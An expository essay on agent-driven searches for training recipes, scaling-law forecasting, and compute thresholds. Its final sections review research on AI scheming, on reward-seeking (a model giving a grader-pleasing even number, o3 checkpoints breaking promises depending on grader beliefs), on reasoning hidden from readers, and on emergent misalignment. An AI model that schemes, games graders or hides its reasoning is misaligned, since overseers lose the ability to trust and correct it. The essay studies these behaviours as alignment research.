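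Agents have so far struggled to choose test scales themselves. In *MLS-Bench*, Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave agents up to three full training runs on each of five language-model pretraining tasks. They then converted the compute of the first two runs into a budget that agents could divide among models of 51 million to 345 million parameters. Only one of the five AI models acting as agents did better with this freedom.

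OpenRSI, a planned benchmark still in preview, would make scale part of the score. In one task, agents design an optimizer for models of six sizes, from 550 million to 2.5 billion parameters. Compute rises about 30-fold from the smallest to the largest. An exponent of 0.06 instead of 0.05 would roughly double the compute-equivalent gain over that range, which is enough to notice if the models are well tuned.

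### Searching for exceptions

Researchers fit a trend to a particular set of recipes. A search that rewards gains over that trend selects for recipes the trend predicts badly, and those are more likely to lie outside the conditions in which researchers fitted it.

For example, suppose a search covers 990 variations on standard recipes, whose true effects have a standard deviation of 1, and ten unfamiliar recipes, whose true effects have a standard deviation of 3. Both groups average zero. On average, the search would include 0.03 standard recipes and 0.9 unfamiliar ones with an effect above 4. The unfamiliar recipes make up 1% of the candidates but about 97% of those above 4. They would still make up 88% if their average effect were 2 points lower.

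A large gain could come from a much lower coefficient, which would leave the regularity intact, or from removing something that the regularity depends on. In Liu and Gore's theory, for instance, the exponent for training time depends on the softmax output, so a recipe that gained a lot by replacing softmax could also change the exponent.

The argument fails if every candidate is a small edit, because no group of candidates has an unusually wide spread. The winner is then likely to be a slightly better-tuned version of a familiar recipe. Many small edits can still add up to a large departure, but researchers can remeasure the scaling curve after every few edits and see when it starts to change.

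Some searches also discard unusually good results. ASI-Arch rejected any design whose training loss was more than 10% below DeltaNet's, on the assumption that a coding error had let the model see the tokens it was supposed to predict. That assumption is sensible, but the rule would also have rejected a real improvement of that size. ASI-Arch's scoring formula also gives a design far above the baseline only a slightly higher score than one moderately above it.

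### Before language-model agents

Automated recipe search is older than language-model agents. In 2016, Andrychowicz and colleagues trained a small neural network to act as an optimizer by rewarding it when another network learned quickly. Such learned optimizers have not displaced hand-written ones in language-model training.

In 2023, a team of mostly Google researchers searched over short programs and found an optimizer they named Lion. Apart from weight decay, Lion moves every weight by the same amount, in a direction set by the sign of an average of recent gradients, so it is closely related to sign descent. Programs that scored well on small tasks did not always do well on larger ones, so the team retested candidates on progressively larger tasks.

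Early architecture searches combined building blocks that people had selected. *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (Jeong, Kim and Kim, 2026) reports that several studies found the set of blocks mattered at least as much as the search method. One attempt to start from basic mathematical operations instead required too much compute to be practical.

Jeong and colleagues had a language model design a network and write several alternatives for each of its parts, then used a conventional evolutionary search to test combinations. This method beat published results on 11 of 17 small tasks, none of which involved training a large language model. The language model's own proposals improved quickly and then stalled, but testing combinations often improved results further, and on one classification task it cut the error from 45.1% to 38.7%. Agents that only propose whole designs may therefore miss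 useful combinations of parts they can already write.

### Recipes that agents have found

Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI, popularized the loop in March 2026 with a program called autoresearch. Kahn (2026), in *‘The Karpathy Loop’*, reports that one agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that sped up the training of a small language model. Karpathy then applied the changes from that 12-layer model to a 24-layer one, where they cut training time by 11%. If their effects multiply, each change saved about 0.6% on average.

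Critics said that autoresearch was mostly a rediscovery of AutoML, the automated tuning that large laboratories had used for years. Karpathy replied that older methods were far weaker, because a language model can write arbitrary code and learn from earlier experiments. The agent can indeed propose changes that those methods could not, but the 20 changes it kept were modest.

Ning and colleagues kept a similar share of trials, 45 of 1,197, or about 4%. Their largest gain was a 39% rise in a small language model's score on a set of standard tests. One agent first found a faster way to compute attention on the available hardware, and later agents used the saved time to train on more tokens. That part of the gain came from running the recipe faster, not from learning more per token. The starting score came from a single run, so luck could have affected the size of the gain.

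ASI-Arch produced new attention layers rather than new settings. At 1.3 billion parameters, its best design scored an average of 0.97 points higher than DeltaNet across 14 tests, while Mamba2, a strong human design, scored 0.34 points higher. The five finalists' average gain over DeltaNet was 0.77 points on tests that the search had used and 0.29 on new ones. The winner's curse would cause such a drop, but Mamba2's advantage over DeltaNet also fell, from 0.71 to −0.13, so the new tests may suit DeltaNet better.

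The five designs also processed 18% to 32% fewer tokens per second than DeltaNet during training. Xu and colleagues compared the models after equal numbers of tokens, which ignores the difference in speed. Their results therefore do not show a compute-equivalent gain above 1.

Prime Intellect ran the most demanding of these searches, with 153 runs by 18 AI models. Each run had eight GPUs, and the longest lasted more than a week. The agents had no internet access and started from a recipe that needed 3,290 steps. Fable 5 reduced this to 2,726, closing 82% of the gap to the best human recipe, which needs 2,600. Anthropic's Opus 5 came second with 2,920 steps, and Kimi K3 third with 2,930. That 10-step difference means little, because two runs by the same model typically differed by about 54 steps after a day.

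The more successful agents treated each result as specific to the recipe they had tested it on. They retried rejected ideas after other parts of the recipe had changed, and removed components that no longer helped. Fable 5 also tested pairs of changes that were harmful separately but useful together, and one late retest saved 31 steps. The simple loop cannot find such pairs because it rejects each change before the other is in place.

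| Search | What the agents changed | Best result | Scales tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | DeltaNet's attention layers | 0.97 points above DeltaNet | Three model sizes |
| Karpathy | Training code and settings | 11% less training time | Two model sizes |
| Ning and colleagues | Whole recipes for three tasks | 0.8% to 39%, depending on the task | One budget per task |
| Prime Intellect | Optimizer and schedule | 17% fewer steps | One model size |

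### Comparisons with human methods

Speedruns reward many small improvements to one recipe. MLS-Bench instead tests whether agents can devise methods that work in several settings, using 140 tasks from 12 areas of machine learning. Each task restricts the agent to changing one component, such as a training objective, and limits the model's size so that the agent cannot succeed just by adding parameters. On each measure, the best human baseline scores 50 and the worst scores 0.

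The best agent, based on Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 36.0, compared with 42.6 for the best human methods. The human average is below 50 because different methods win in different settings. The agent did better than the human methods on optimization and theory, with 50.1 against 41.3, but worse in most other areas. Experts who reviewed the submissions found that agents mainly recombined parts of the baselines they had seen. The agents rarely introduced new components, and usually gave no reason why those components should help.

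Lyu and colleagues also ran two longer searches that had access to only two of a task's three settings. With more searching, scores on those two settings held steady or rose, while scores on the hidden setting fell, because the methods had overfit to the visible settings.

The models in that benchmark date from spring 2026, and newer ones are stronger. Epoch AI's October test gave two of the newer models, Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 3,000 GPU-hours each to match a method from a recent paper they had not seen. In that method, a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for its slower training, and Fable 5's did not improve performance. Owen and Bye say Sol's small gain seems to have come from copying older methods.

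Newer models that had probably seen the paper in training also fell short of its result, so implementing the idea was difficult as well as coming up with it. But the test covers only one human invention, so it is weak evidence of how often agents would succeed on others.

### Distance from human recipes

The recipes that agents have found so far are similar to human ones. Prime Intellect's agents won by rescaling gradients better, limiting the size of weights and updates, keeping the learning rate high for longer, and averaging the weights near the end of training. All of these resemble published techniques. ASI-Arch's designs differ most from human ones, but the best are still DeltaNet variants that combine gates and convolutions, both standard components.

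None of these searches has shown a change in a scaling exponent, and most could not have. Measuring an exponent requires well-tuned runs at several scales, and Prime Intellect used only one model size. Karpathy's result covers two sizes but gives the speedup only at the larger one. ASI-Arch's three sizes are not directly comparable, because the two smaller models were trained on 1 billion tokens and the largest on 15 billion. Xu and colleagues also judged the largest by test scores instead of a fitted loss curve. The gains could all be changes in the coefficient, or an exponent could have changed undetected.

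### Whether larger departures are likely

Agents may stay near human recipes partly because they learned about recipes from human papers. Xu and colleagues had a language model classify the source of each design idea in ASI-Arch. About 52% of the ideas came from a library of published work, 38% from the system's own experiments and 10% from neither. Among the 105 best designs, only 6.6% came from neither, so the more original ideas did worse.

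Scoring also favors familiar recipes. An unfamiliar design is tested briefly and at small scale against a recipe whose parts people have tuned together for years. Even a good design may need several further changes before it scores higher, and a search that requires an improvement at every step will reject it before those changes are made. The low share of original ideas among ASI-Arch's winners could reflect this handicap as much as the quality of the ideas.

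The case for larger departures from standard recipes rests partly on how quickly agents are improving. In Prime Intellect's task, GPT-5.5 closed 8% of the gap to the human record and GPT-5.6 Sol closed 36%, while Opus 4.8 closed 39% and Opus 5 closed 54%. Owen and Bye also expect that agents from a year earlier would have scored far worse on their test. But these scores measure how well agents improve recipes, and Prime Intellect saw little novelty even from the best models.

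Larger budgets could matter more, because they allow searches to test unfamiliar designs properly. OpenRSI plans to give each run of its optimizer task 18,432 GPU-hours, enough to compare recipes across sizes instead of at one small scale. A search that tries thousands of unfamiliar designs also succeeds if even one of them scales better than the transformer.

Searches that work like current ones will probably depart only slightly from standard recipes. Prime Intellect could not tell whether the lack of new ideas came from its task or from a limit of the models. One test would be to give the same agents two versions of a search, one that scores recipes at a single small size and one that rewards faster improvement across several sizes. If the second version produced less familiar recipes, the scoring would have been holding the agents back. If the agents still recombined known techniques,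 they would more likely be limited by the ideas they propose.

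## Capability forecasts under an unfamiliar recipe

Many forecasts of what future AI models will be able to do start from the compute that developers are likely to have. They take three steps:

1. Multiply the physical compute by an estimate of algorithmic efficiency. The product, known as effective compute, goes into a scaling law, which gives a loss.
2. Convert the loss into scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests of ability.
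3. Judge from experience with earlier models what those scores mean for real work.

The first step assumes that the scaling law keeps its form and exponent as recipes improve. The second relies on the relation between loss and test scores, and the third relies on a looser pattern that has no accepted formula. An unfamiliar recipe could disrupt any of these, and the observable effects would depend on which one failed.

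| What changes | What a forecaster would see | What could reveal it in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient | Loss off by the same compute factor at every scale | A well-tuned comparison at one size |
| Exponent | An error that grows with compute | Runs at widely spaced sizes |
| Form of the law | Large runs that leave the fitted curve | Runs past the point where the curve bends |
| Relation between loss and ability | The expected loss, but unexpected scores or usefulness | Direct tests of trained models |

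### Effective compute

*Algorithmic progress in language models* estimates efficiency from more than 200 evaluations of models published between 2012 and 2023. It keeps the standard scaling law but replaces the number of parameters N and training tokens D with effective values that grow with the publication year Y:

N_eff = N · e^(a(Y − Y0)) and D_eff = D · e^(b(Y − Y0))

Here Y0 is a reference year, and a and b are rates of progress. A newer model counts as an older one with more parameters and more training text. Compute is proportional to N times D, so effective compute grows at rate a + b when physical compute stays fixed. In the preferred fit, effective compute doubles every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months).

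The paper's best-known figure, a 22,000x gain from 2014 to 2023, comes from applying a slightly faster rate, averaged over ten versions of the model, to the whole period. Physical compute grew about a millionfold over those years, so effective compute grew about 22 billionfold. The paper calls the 22,000x figure a naive extrapolation and says none of its data shows a gain of even 10,000x. The figure is also very uncertain, since over nine years a doubling time of 14.3 months gives a gain of about 190x and a doubling time of 4.5 months gives about 17 million.

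In these formulas, progress lowers the coefficients but doesn't change the exponents. The paper also tested versions in which the exponents changed over time. When exponent changes were the only source of progress, the fit predicted held-out models about as badly as a fit with no progress. When both kinds of progress were possible, lower coefficients accounted for nearly all of it. The paper therefore left exponent changes out.

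This is weak evidence that exponents stayed fixed. Budgets grew throughout the period, so a gain that depended on scale could look like steady progress in efficiency. The version with both kinds of progress also predicted held-out models as accurately as the preferred version.

The assumption of shared exponents matters for individual innovations. The paper's fit gives the transformer a gain of 6.6x over other architectures at 10^22 operations and 7.2x at 10^25. Gundlach and colleagues, who let the exponents differ, put the gain over an LSTM at about 350x near 10^22 operations. The baselines are not the same, but a fit with shared exponents is unlikely to have produced a gain that grew so much with compute. The 60x quoted earlier differs from both because it comes from a direct comparison on one translation test.

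If a new recipe's gain depends on scale, no single multiplier is right. Suppose a forecaster measures a 2x gain in small runs and expects a thousandfold increase in compute. Assuming a constant gain, they would forecast effective compute of 2,000 times the small-run level. But if the scaling exponent is 0.06 for the new recipe and 0.05 for the old one, the gain quadruples over that range, and the correct figure is about 8,000. The reducible loss is then 7% lower than forecast. If the gain instead shrinks with scale, the constant multiplier overestimates effective compute.

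### From loss to test scores

Even a perfect loss forecast may do little to predict a model's score on a particular test. As loss fell, scores on most of the tasks that Lourie and colleagues reanalyzed dropped, rose and then dropped, jumped suddenly, or followed no clear trend. The results also depended on the text used to measure loss. On one conversational question-answering test, the ranking of two training datasets reversed when the researchers measured loss on computer code instead of web text.

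Some of this irregularity comes from how people run the tests. A common-sense test gave an erratic curve in one study and a clean one in another that used a different number of answer choices. In one study, a reading test showed no trend only because the models covered too narrow a range of losses.

Under a fixed recipe, prediction can work well. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, skipped the loss and predicted scores directly from compute C with

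−log Q = A/C^α

where Q is the share of correct answers, adjusted for guessing on multiple-choice tests, and A and α are constants for each benchmark. The formula gives an S-shaped curve. If α is 0.2 and Q is 50% at some budget, Q is 18% at a hundredth of that budget and 76% at a hundred times it.

One study fitted a formula that predicts benchmark scores directly from training compute, using runs of up to 6 × 10^21 operations, and tested it on runs up to 6.7 times larger. The average error across 12 benchmarks was 2.0 percentage points, ranging from 0.5 on a set of science questions to 5.6 on school mathematics problems. Every run used the same architecture and the same ratio of tokens to parameters, so the fitted constants describe only one recipe. When a direct formula predicts the wrong score, it is also hard to tell why, because the loss or the relation between loss and ability could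 have differed from what was expected.

Machine learning can replace the formula used to forecast capabilities. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a network to predict a model's later accuracy from its earlier scores and its losses on individual tokens. The network's average error on 66 tasks was 1.99%, against 3.56% for fitted S-curves, and it also worked on model families outside its training data. That data came entirely from public models, though, so a recipe unlike any of theirs would be a harder test.

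The best reason for optimism about predicting ability from loss is that Llama, GPT and Mamba models with equal loss had similar test losses when trained on the same data. Mayilvahanan and colleagues suggest that common architectures and training setups may have very similar inductive biases. If so, the relation between loss and ability is stable partly because people have tried only a narrow range of recipes. Loss alone also cannot predict ability when a recipe search changes the data mixture.

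### From scores to real work

The last step may already be getting weaker. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found models still weaker at tasks requiring judgment than at coding. When METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful.

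Reinforcement learning probably contributes to this gap, since it works best where a program can check the answer. A recipe that pushed checkable skills further ahead of the rest would make benchmark scores a worse guide to general usefulness, even if every score matched its forecast.

### Trends that ignore the recipe

Some forecasters avoid the whole chain and extend a trend in measured ability. METR's time horizon is the best-known example. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. METR (2026) put the doubling time at 196.5 days over the whole record and 130.8 days from 2023 onwards, or growth of 3.6x and 6.9x a year. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into a single scale for tracking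 models over time.

These trends include the effects of past recipe changes. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt estimated a doubling time of about 135 days for 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days over the longer record (*My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, 2025). Developers had greatly expanded reinforcement learning by then, but there had been no very large jump. A major recipe change therefore made the trend steeper, but the trend still had some use for forecasting.

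Extrapolating a trend cannot predict a break in it, however, because a new recipe adds no data until someone trains and tests a model with it. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes a January 2026 forecast that the longest 50% horizon would rise from about five hours to about 24 by the end of the year. Within two months, a new model measured about 12 hours, and Cotra already considered the forecast much too low.

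A break in the trend would also not be obvious once it happened. The confidence interval for that 12-hour estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which is about 16 months of progress at the faster doubling time, so a model a full year ahead of the trend could fall inside it. The trend's slope is more certain than the individual estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis of METR's data, found that doubling times changed by less than 10% under every variation, but that a systematic error in the human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

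METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues describe the abilities most relevant to AI research as increasingly hard to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026).

### Rules based on training compute

Some laws also use compute as a stand-in for ability. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and its provider must then assess and reduce the risks. A US executive order set a similar threshold at 10^26 operations, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

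Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, argues that such rules weaken when pretraining compute no longer predicts a model's abilities. Compute is convenient for regulators because it is scarce, trackable, and roughly predictive of what a model will be able to do, and because it lets them focus on a few large companies. Caputo was mainly concerned with reasoning models and drew on disputed reports that larger pretraining runs were bringing smaller returns, but the argument applies equally to a better recipe. With a compute-equivalent gain of 4x, a developer could match a model trained with 10^25 operations under the old recipe using only 2.5 × 10^24, well below the EU's threshold, and more companies could afford to do so.

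Regulators could lower the compute threshold to compensate. They would need to know only the gain at the threshold, so a changed exponent would not add difficulty if someone had measured the gain at that scale. No threshold would work well if models with equal compute and equal loss differed widely in ability. As a safeguard, the EU's law also lets the European Commission classify a model by its capabilities and requires it to keep the criteria up to date. Caputo still expects the number to matter more in practice than the word "presumption" suggests, since it gives a busy regulator a clear cutoff.

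### Remeasuring the curve

The main reply to these worries is that developers can measure a new recipe as they measured the old one. They train a series of small models of increasing size (a ladder), fit a new scaling law to the results, and check the law against a larger run that they left out of the fit. Krajewski and colleagues report that OpenAI forecast GPT-4's average performance on a set of programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute.

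A ladder is informative only if every model on it is well tuned. Tuning the largest models from scratch takes too much compute, so developers tune small ones and transfer the settings. Maximal update parameterization, or µP, makes this possible by keeping the best settings nearly the same as a network gets wider. Krajewski and colleagues chose their learning rate this way. The scaling rule depends on the optimizer and differs between Adam and Muon, so an unfamiliar optimizer may need a newly derived rule before its ladder is informative.

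Small models also need far more tuning than researchers usually give them. *Small-Scale Experiments* fitted scaling laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters, using random hyperparameter searches. With 4 or 16 settings per model size, no reliable law appeared. With 64, the law was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. Tuning became easier with scale, as the share of settings that came close to the best loss rose from 7.9% at 4 million parameters to 28.1% at 134 million.

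That much tuning is practical because small runs use little compute. One run at a billion parameters takes as much compute as 1,024 runs at 34 million or 65,536 at 4 million. Trying 256 settings at each of four sizes from 4 million to 34 million parameters therefore takes about a third of the compute of one billion-parameter run.

The larger test run accounts for most of the added compute. For a planned run of 10^25 operations, a test at 10^23 adds 1%, or 10% if the developer has to repeat it ten times to tune it. If the ladder ended at 10^21, exponents of 0.05 and 0.06 would predict reducible losses that differ by about 5% at the test run, enough to tell the exponents apart. The test would not reveal a bend in the curve beyond 10^23, because the final hundredfold increase in compute would remain untested.

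### Agents as experimenters

AI agents that invent recipes could also remeasure them, but they are not yet good at choosing which training runs to do. *SLDBench v2* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave eight agent systems 30 tasks built from real training records. In each task, an agent had to find a formula that predicted the results of larger runs it could not see. The score was R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than guessing the average of the hidden results every time.

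When the agents received all the smaller results at the start, every system had a median score between 0.72 and 0.75. In a second version, they had to request each result and were charged according to the resources originally used to produce it, usually compute. The total charge had no limit, but the medians fell to between 0.24 and 0.57, and prediction errors rose by a factor of 1.5 to 4.7. Agents that requested every result did as well as before, so the drop came from which results the other agents chose. Those agents preferred experiments with low charges, which often left out the conditions that mattered at larger scale.

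One failure is especially relevant to new recipes. An agent learned the shape of the curve from four groups of runs, obtained only two early results from each of 14 others, and assumed that all the groups had the same exponent. Its predictions were far worse than predicting the average, and 96% of the error came from those 14 groups. A few larger runs in those groups could have tested the assumption. Meng and colleagues deliberately kept tasks that a standard power law predicts poorly, so an ordinary remeasurement may be easier than these tasks.

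### Speed and secrecy

A remeasured scaling law is reliable only until the training recipe changes. According to Newsroom America, a METR study found that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. If training efficiency also improved twice as fast, it would double about every four months instead of every 8.4. Agents would speed up remeasurement too, but each remeasurement would still require substantial compute for a large test run.

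A second difficulty is that a company would want to keep a better recipe and its scaling curve secret. The developer could then have an accurate forecast while regulators and the public still relied on the old curve. The study itself illustrates this difficulty. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR also says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

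### What small runs cannot show

A ladder provides little evidence about where the loss will level off. *Small-Scale Experiments* compared two places to put normalization layers, which keep the signals inside a transformer at a steady size. The older arrangement seemed likely to do better at scales beyond the experiment when each design had its own irreducible loss, but the newer one stayed ahead when both shared one value. Sharing the value makes sense in principle, but it assumes that neither design levels off early, which is one of the failures a forecaster would want to detect.

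Small models lack some abilities altogether. Krajewski and colleagues fitted their formula only to runs that scored at least five percentage points above chance, so it cannot be fitted until models begin to succeed. Finer measurements help in some cases. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes PassUntil, which can detect very low success rates. A model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts will almost certainly score zero on an ordinary test, but repeated sampling can show that rate rising from one model size to the next.

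Small pretraining runs do not cover reinforcement learning, which is a further stage of training. Before developers can forecast what a new recipe will produce, they also have to run reinforcement learning on the ladder of small models and test the resulting models directly.

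## Expectations about model behavior under an unfamiliar recipe

Developers can test a finished model in only some of the situations it will meet. For the rest, and for models they have not yet trained, they rely on experience with earlier models. Four expectations matter most for safety, and each depends on an ingredient of current recipes that a new recipe might lack.

| Expectation | Ingredient it depends on | Change that could weaken it |
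|---|---|---|
| The model has human-like concepts and a human-like character | Pretraining on text that people wrote | Little human text, or much more reinforcement learning |
| The model writes out its reasoning in readable words | Long calculations have to pass through written tokens | A network that reasons through its internal activations |
| Training finds simple solutions, not deceptive ones | The inductive bias of the architecture and optimizer | A learner with a different bias |
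| Trained traits spread to new situations | Internal features that many situations share | Representations that handle each situation separately |

### Personas from human text

Anthropic's *persona selection model* is one explanation of why AI assistants resemble people. A network that learns to predict human text also learns to imitate many characters, or personas. Later training selects one of them, the assistant, and refines it. Anthropic regards human-like behavior as the default and admits that it would not know how to train an assistant that wasn't human-like.

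If this explanation is right, the expectation should still mostly hold under a new optimizer, but it might not under a recipe that replaced most human text with simulated environments.

Some familiar concepts might still apply even after that change. In *Towards a Science of Capable Autonomous Agents & Provable Safety*, Nayebi (2026) asks what a competent agent must contain, regardless of how developers built it. Nayebi draws on a result about agents that observe their whole environment and choose actions without randomness. If such an agent performs well enough on every goal in a rich family of multi-step tasks, it must contain a good estimate of how its actions change the environment. But two agents with the same model of the world can pursue different goals, so this result gives no reason to expect a human-like character.

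Reinforcement learning can also change a persona without any change to pretraining. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, had a 2-billion-parameter chat model assign its own reward, from 0 to 9, for its answers to 2,400 questions, mostly about itself. The 60 runs used the same starting model and the same questions in the same order, and differed only in random seed and in which of two wordings was used to request the reward. Some of the trained models claimed human-like feelings, some professed love for the universe, and others wrote hyphenated nonsense. Rewards with no criteria are far from normal practice, but the experiment suggests that pretraining makes many personas available and later training determines which one appears.

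### Reasoning in words

A transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, so Marin's 33-layer model, for example, can do at most 33 layers of computation in sequence before it has to output a token. Longer calculations must continue through the tokens it outputs, which become part of its input. People can follow these steps because the model learned ordinary language in pretraining.

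A network that fed its internal activations back into itself could reason at length without writing anything. Reinforcement learning that rewards only final answers is a less drastic change, but it could also make a model's written reasoning harder to follow, because it does not directly reward readable intermediate steps.

Written reasoning is already an incomplete guide to what a model is doing. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a model that was asked for a random odd number and also given a stray block of metadata about a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4. Its motive was visible in its reasoning in this case, but Højmark and colleagues warn that a model can act on beliefs about its grader without writing them down.

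### The dispute over scheming

A schemer is an AI that behaves well in training in order to gain power later. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's 2023 report *Scheming AIs* examined whether ordinary training would produce one. According to the counting argument, good behavior in training would help an AI pursue almost any long-term goal afterwards, so a great many goals could lead to scheming. Only a few would make the AI behave well for the reasons its developers intended. If training selects only for good behavior, it therefore seems more likely to produce a schemer.

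The simplicity argument is that training tends to favor simple solutions, and so many goals support scheming that some are probably simpler than the one developers want. Carlsmith also gave reasons for doubt. A schemer has to work out that good behavior serves its goal, which takes extra computation that training might eliminate, and the differences in simplicity between goals may be tiny. Carlsmith put the probability of scheming at about 25% if developers used baseline methods to train AIs capable of it.

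Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in 2024, in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, that the same reasoning would imply that neural networks cannot generalize. Suppose a network classifies inputs made of ten yes-or-no values and has learned the correct labels for 1,000 of the 1,024 possible inputs. The other 24 can be labeled in about 17 million ways, only one of which is entirely correct. Counting makes it look almost impossible for the network to label all 24 correctly, yet networks often generalize well. Belrose and Pope also doubted that a network contains a separate goal that could vary while the rest of it stayed the same.

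Their reply refutes the argument from counting all solutions as equally likely, but one could instead give simpler solutions more weight. Suppose there are a million scheming solutions for each aligned one, and each extra bit of complexity halves a solution's probability. The odds are then about 1,000 to 1 in favor of scheming if scheming solutions need 10 more bits than aligned ones, and about 1,000 to 1 against it if they need 30 more. Nobody can measure that 20-bit difference in a real network. The odds would also depend on the recipe, because optimizers differ in how strongly they are biased toward simple solutions.

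Both sides therefore need facts about training. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* divides these facts into two kinds: how strongly training reinforces the behavior that a way of thinking produces, and how likely that way of thinking was to begin with. The initial likelihood matters because several kinds of reasoning often earn the same reward. In the simplified setting of *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, the strategies a model tries early can determine which one it learns.

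Much of the theory also assumes that training has one fixed objective. *Optimisation over non-stationary distributions creates weirder minds* points out that developers already alternate between several objectives. An unfamiliar recipe could move further from the theory's assumptions, but it might just as easily make scheming less likely as more likely.

### Traits that reinforcement learning favors

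Researchers have begun to measure how training selects among behaviors. In GRPO, a common method of reinforcement learning, the advantage of an answer is its reward minus the average reward for the model's answers to the same prompt, divided by the standard deviation of those rewards. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives the increase per batch in a behavior's log-weight, which determines how often it appears, as

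Δθ = c · π · Ā

where π is the share of answers that show the behavior, Ā is their average advantage and c is a constant of the training recipe. A behavior that appears in 1% of answers with an advantage of 1 gains as much from a batch as one that appears in 10% with an advantage of 0.1. A behavior that never appears gains nothing.

Beam's developers compared predicted with actual reward gains across 318 training runs. They found that a model's behavior before reinforcement learning predicts its later behavior, but that reinforcement learning can greatly change how common a behavior is. Combining a behavior's initial frequency with its advantage improved the predictions. Developers using a new recipe would have to measure c again, and they might need a different formula if the recipe's update rule were unlike GRPO's.

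A trait can spread even if it has no effect on the reward. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), a simulated policy learned from rewards that depended only on the quality of its actions. A separate trait became more common when it tended to accompany good actions and rarer when it tended to accompany bad ones. The results closely matched the Price equation, which biologists use to calculate how selection changes a trait, based on its covariance with reproductive success.

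Reward-seeking, which means acting on beliefs about what the grader rewards, is a particular concern. Højmark and colleagues measured it by fine-tuning two copies of a model on invented articles, papers and textbooks in which graders and another authority had conflicting preferences. In the first copy's documents, graders rewarded list comprehensions, a compact way of writing Python code, while the other authority preferred ordinary loops. The second copy's documents reversed these preferences. The grader gap is the rate at which the first copy writes comprehensions minus the rate for the second. For example, rates of 80% and 30% give a gap of 50 percentage points. The gap would be negative if the model sided with the other authority.

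Højmark and colleagues applied this method to several checkpoints from one run of reinforcement learning on OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. The grader gap tended to grow during the run, while gaps between authorities other than the grader stayed small. The model's honesty also came to depend more on the grader. In one test, the model could finish its task only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. At an early checkpoint, whether it broke the promise depended little on its beliefs about the grader, but at a late checkpoint it depended heavily on them.

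They checked the method on gpt-oss-120b, an open model that Redwood Research had trained to exploit flaws in its rewards. Its gap on comprehensions was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The gap does not show why a model follows its grader. The model might want approval for its own sake, or it might seek approval to protect another goal, as a schemer would. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motivations close to reward-seeking are at least as plausible.

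The mix of training tasks could affect how much reward-seeking develops. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, uses a mathematical framework of how traits change to predict that, with compute fixed, more varied training favors strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. For example, if training consists of 1,000 updates in a single environment, all of them can strengthen a habit that works only there. If the updates are split equally among 100 environments, only 10 can strengthen each such habit, while all 1,000 still strengthen a strategy of pleasing the grader.

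*Physics of RL* found a similar relation in an earlier toy model, where reward-seeking could start out rarer and still dominate if training was more varied. A recipe search that added environments to raise test scores might therefore increase reward-seeking by accident. But doing what the user wants is also a general strategy, and reward-seeking has an advantage over it only where graders reward something else.

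### How far trained behavior spreads

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, can make it deceptive or harmful in unrelated conversations. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues tested whether good behavior spreads the same way. They replaced 5% of OpenAI's usual reinforcement-learning data with realistic conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. They trained a baseline model on the usual data alone, with the same compute.

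The new model did better on 44 of 53 independently designed tests and significantly worse on three, and its scores improved by an average of 9.1 percentage points. When the added conversations covered only health, the model still did better on 17 of 19 tests about other subjects. On impossible coding problems, which a model can pass only by cheating, it scored 0.40 for not cheating, compared with 0.14 for the baseline. Rewarding general helpfulness in the original mix of conversations did not significantly improve results on ten representative tests, so the change in rewards was essential.

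The new model also resisted harmful instructions better than the baseline did. When both were told to act as a careless medical adviser, the new model's average score on health tests fell from 0.455 to 0.336, while the baseline's fell from 0.395 to 0.144. A model that had only learned what alignment graders reward could also score well on many of these tests. The new model's resistance to harmful instructions is some evidence against that explanation, but measuring its grader gap would be a more direct check.

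The effect may depend on the model. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) reproduced the main results with GPT-OSS-20B but found much weaker effects in two other open models. They suspect that their training data was not good enough for those models and that newer models had less room to improve.

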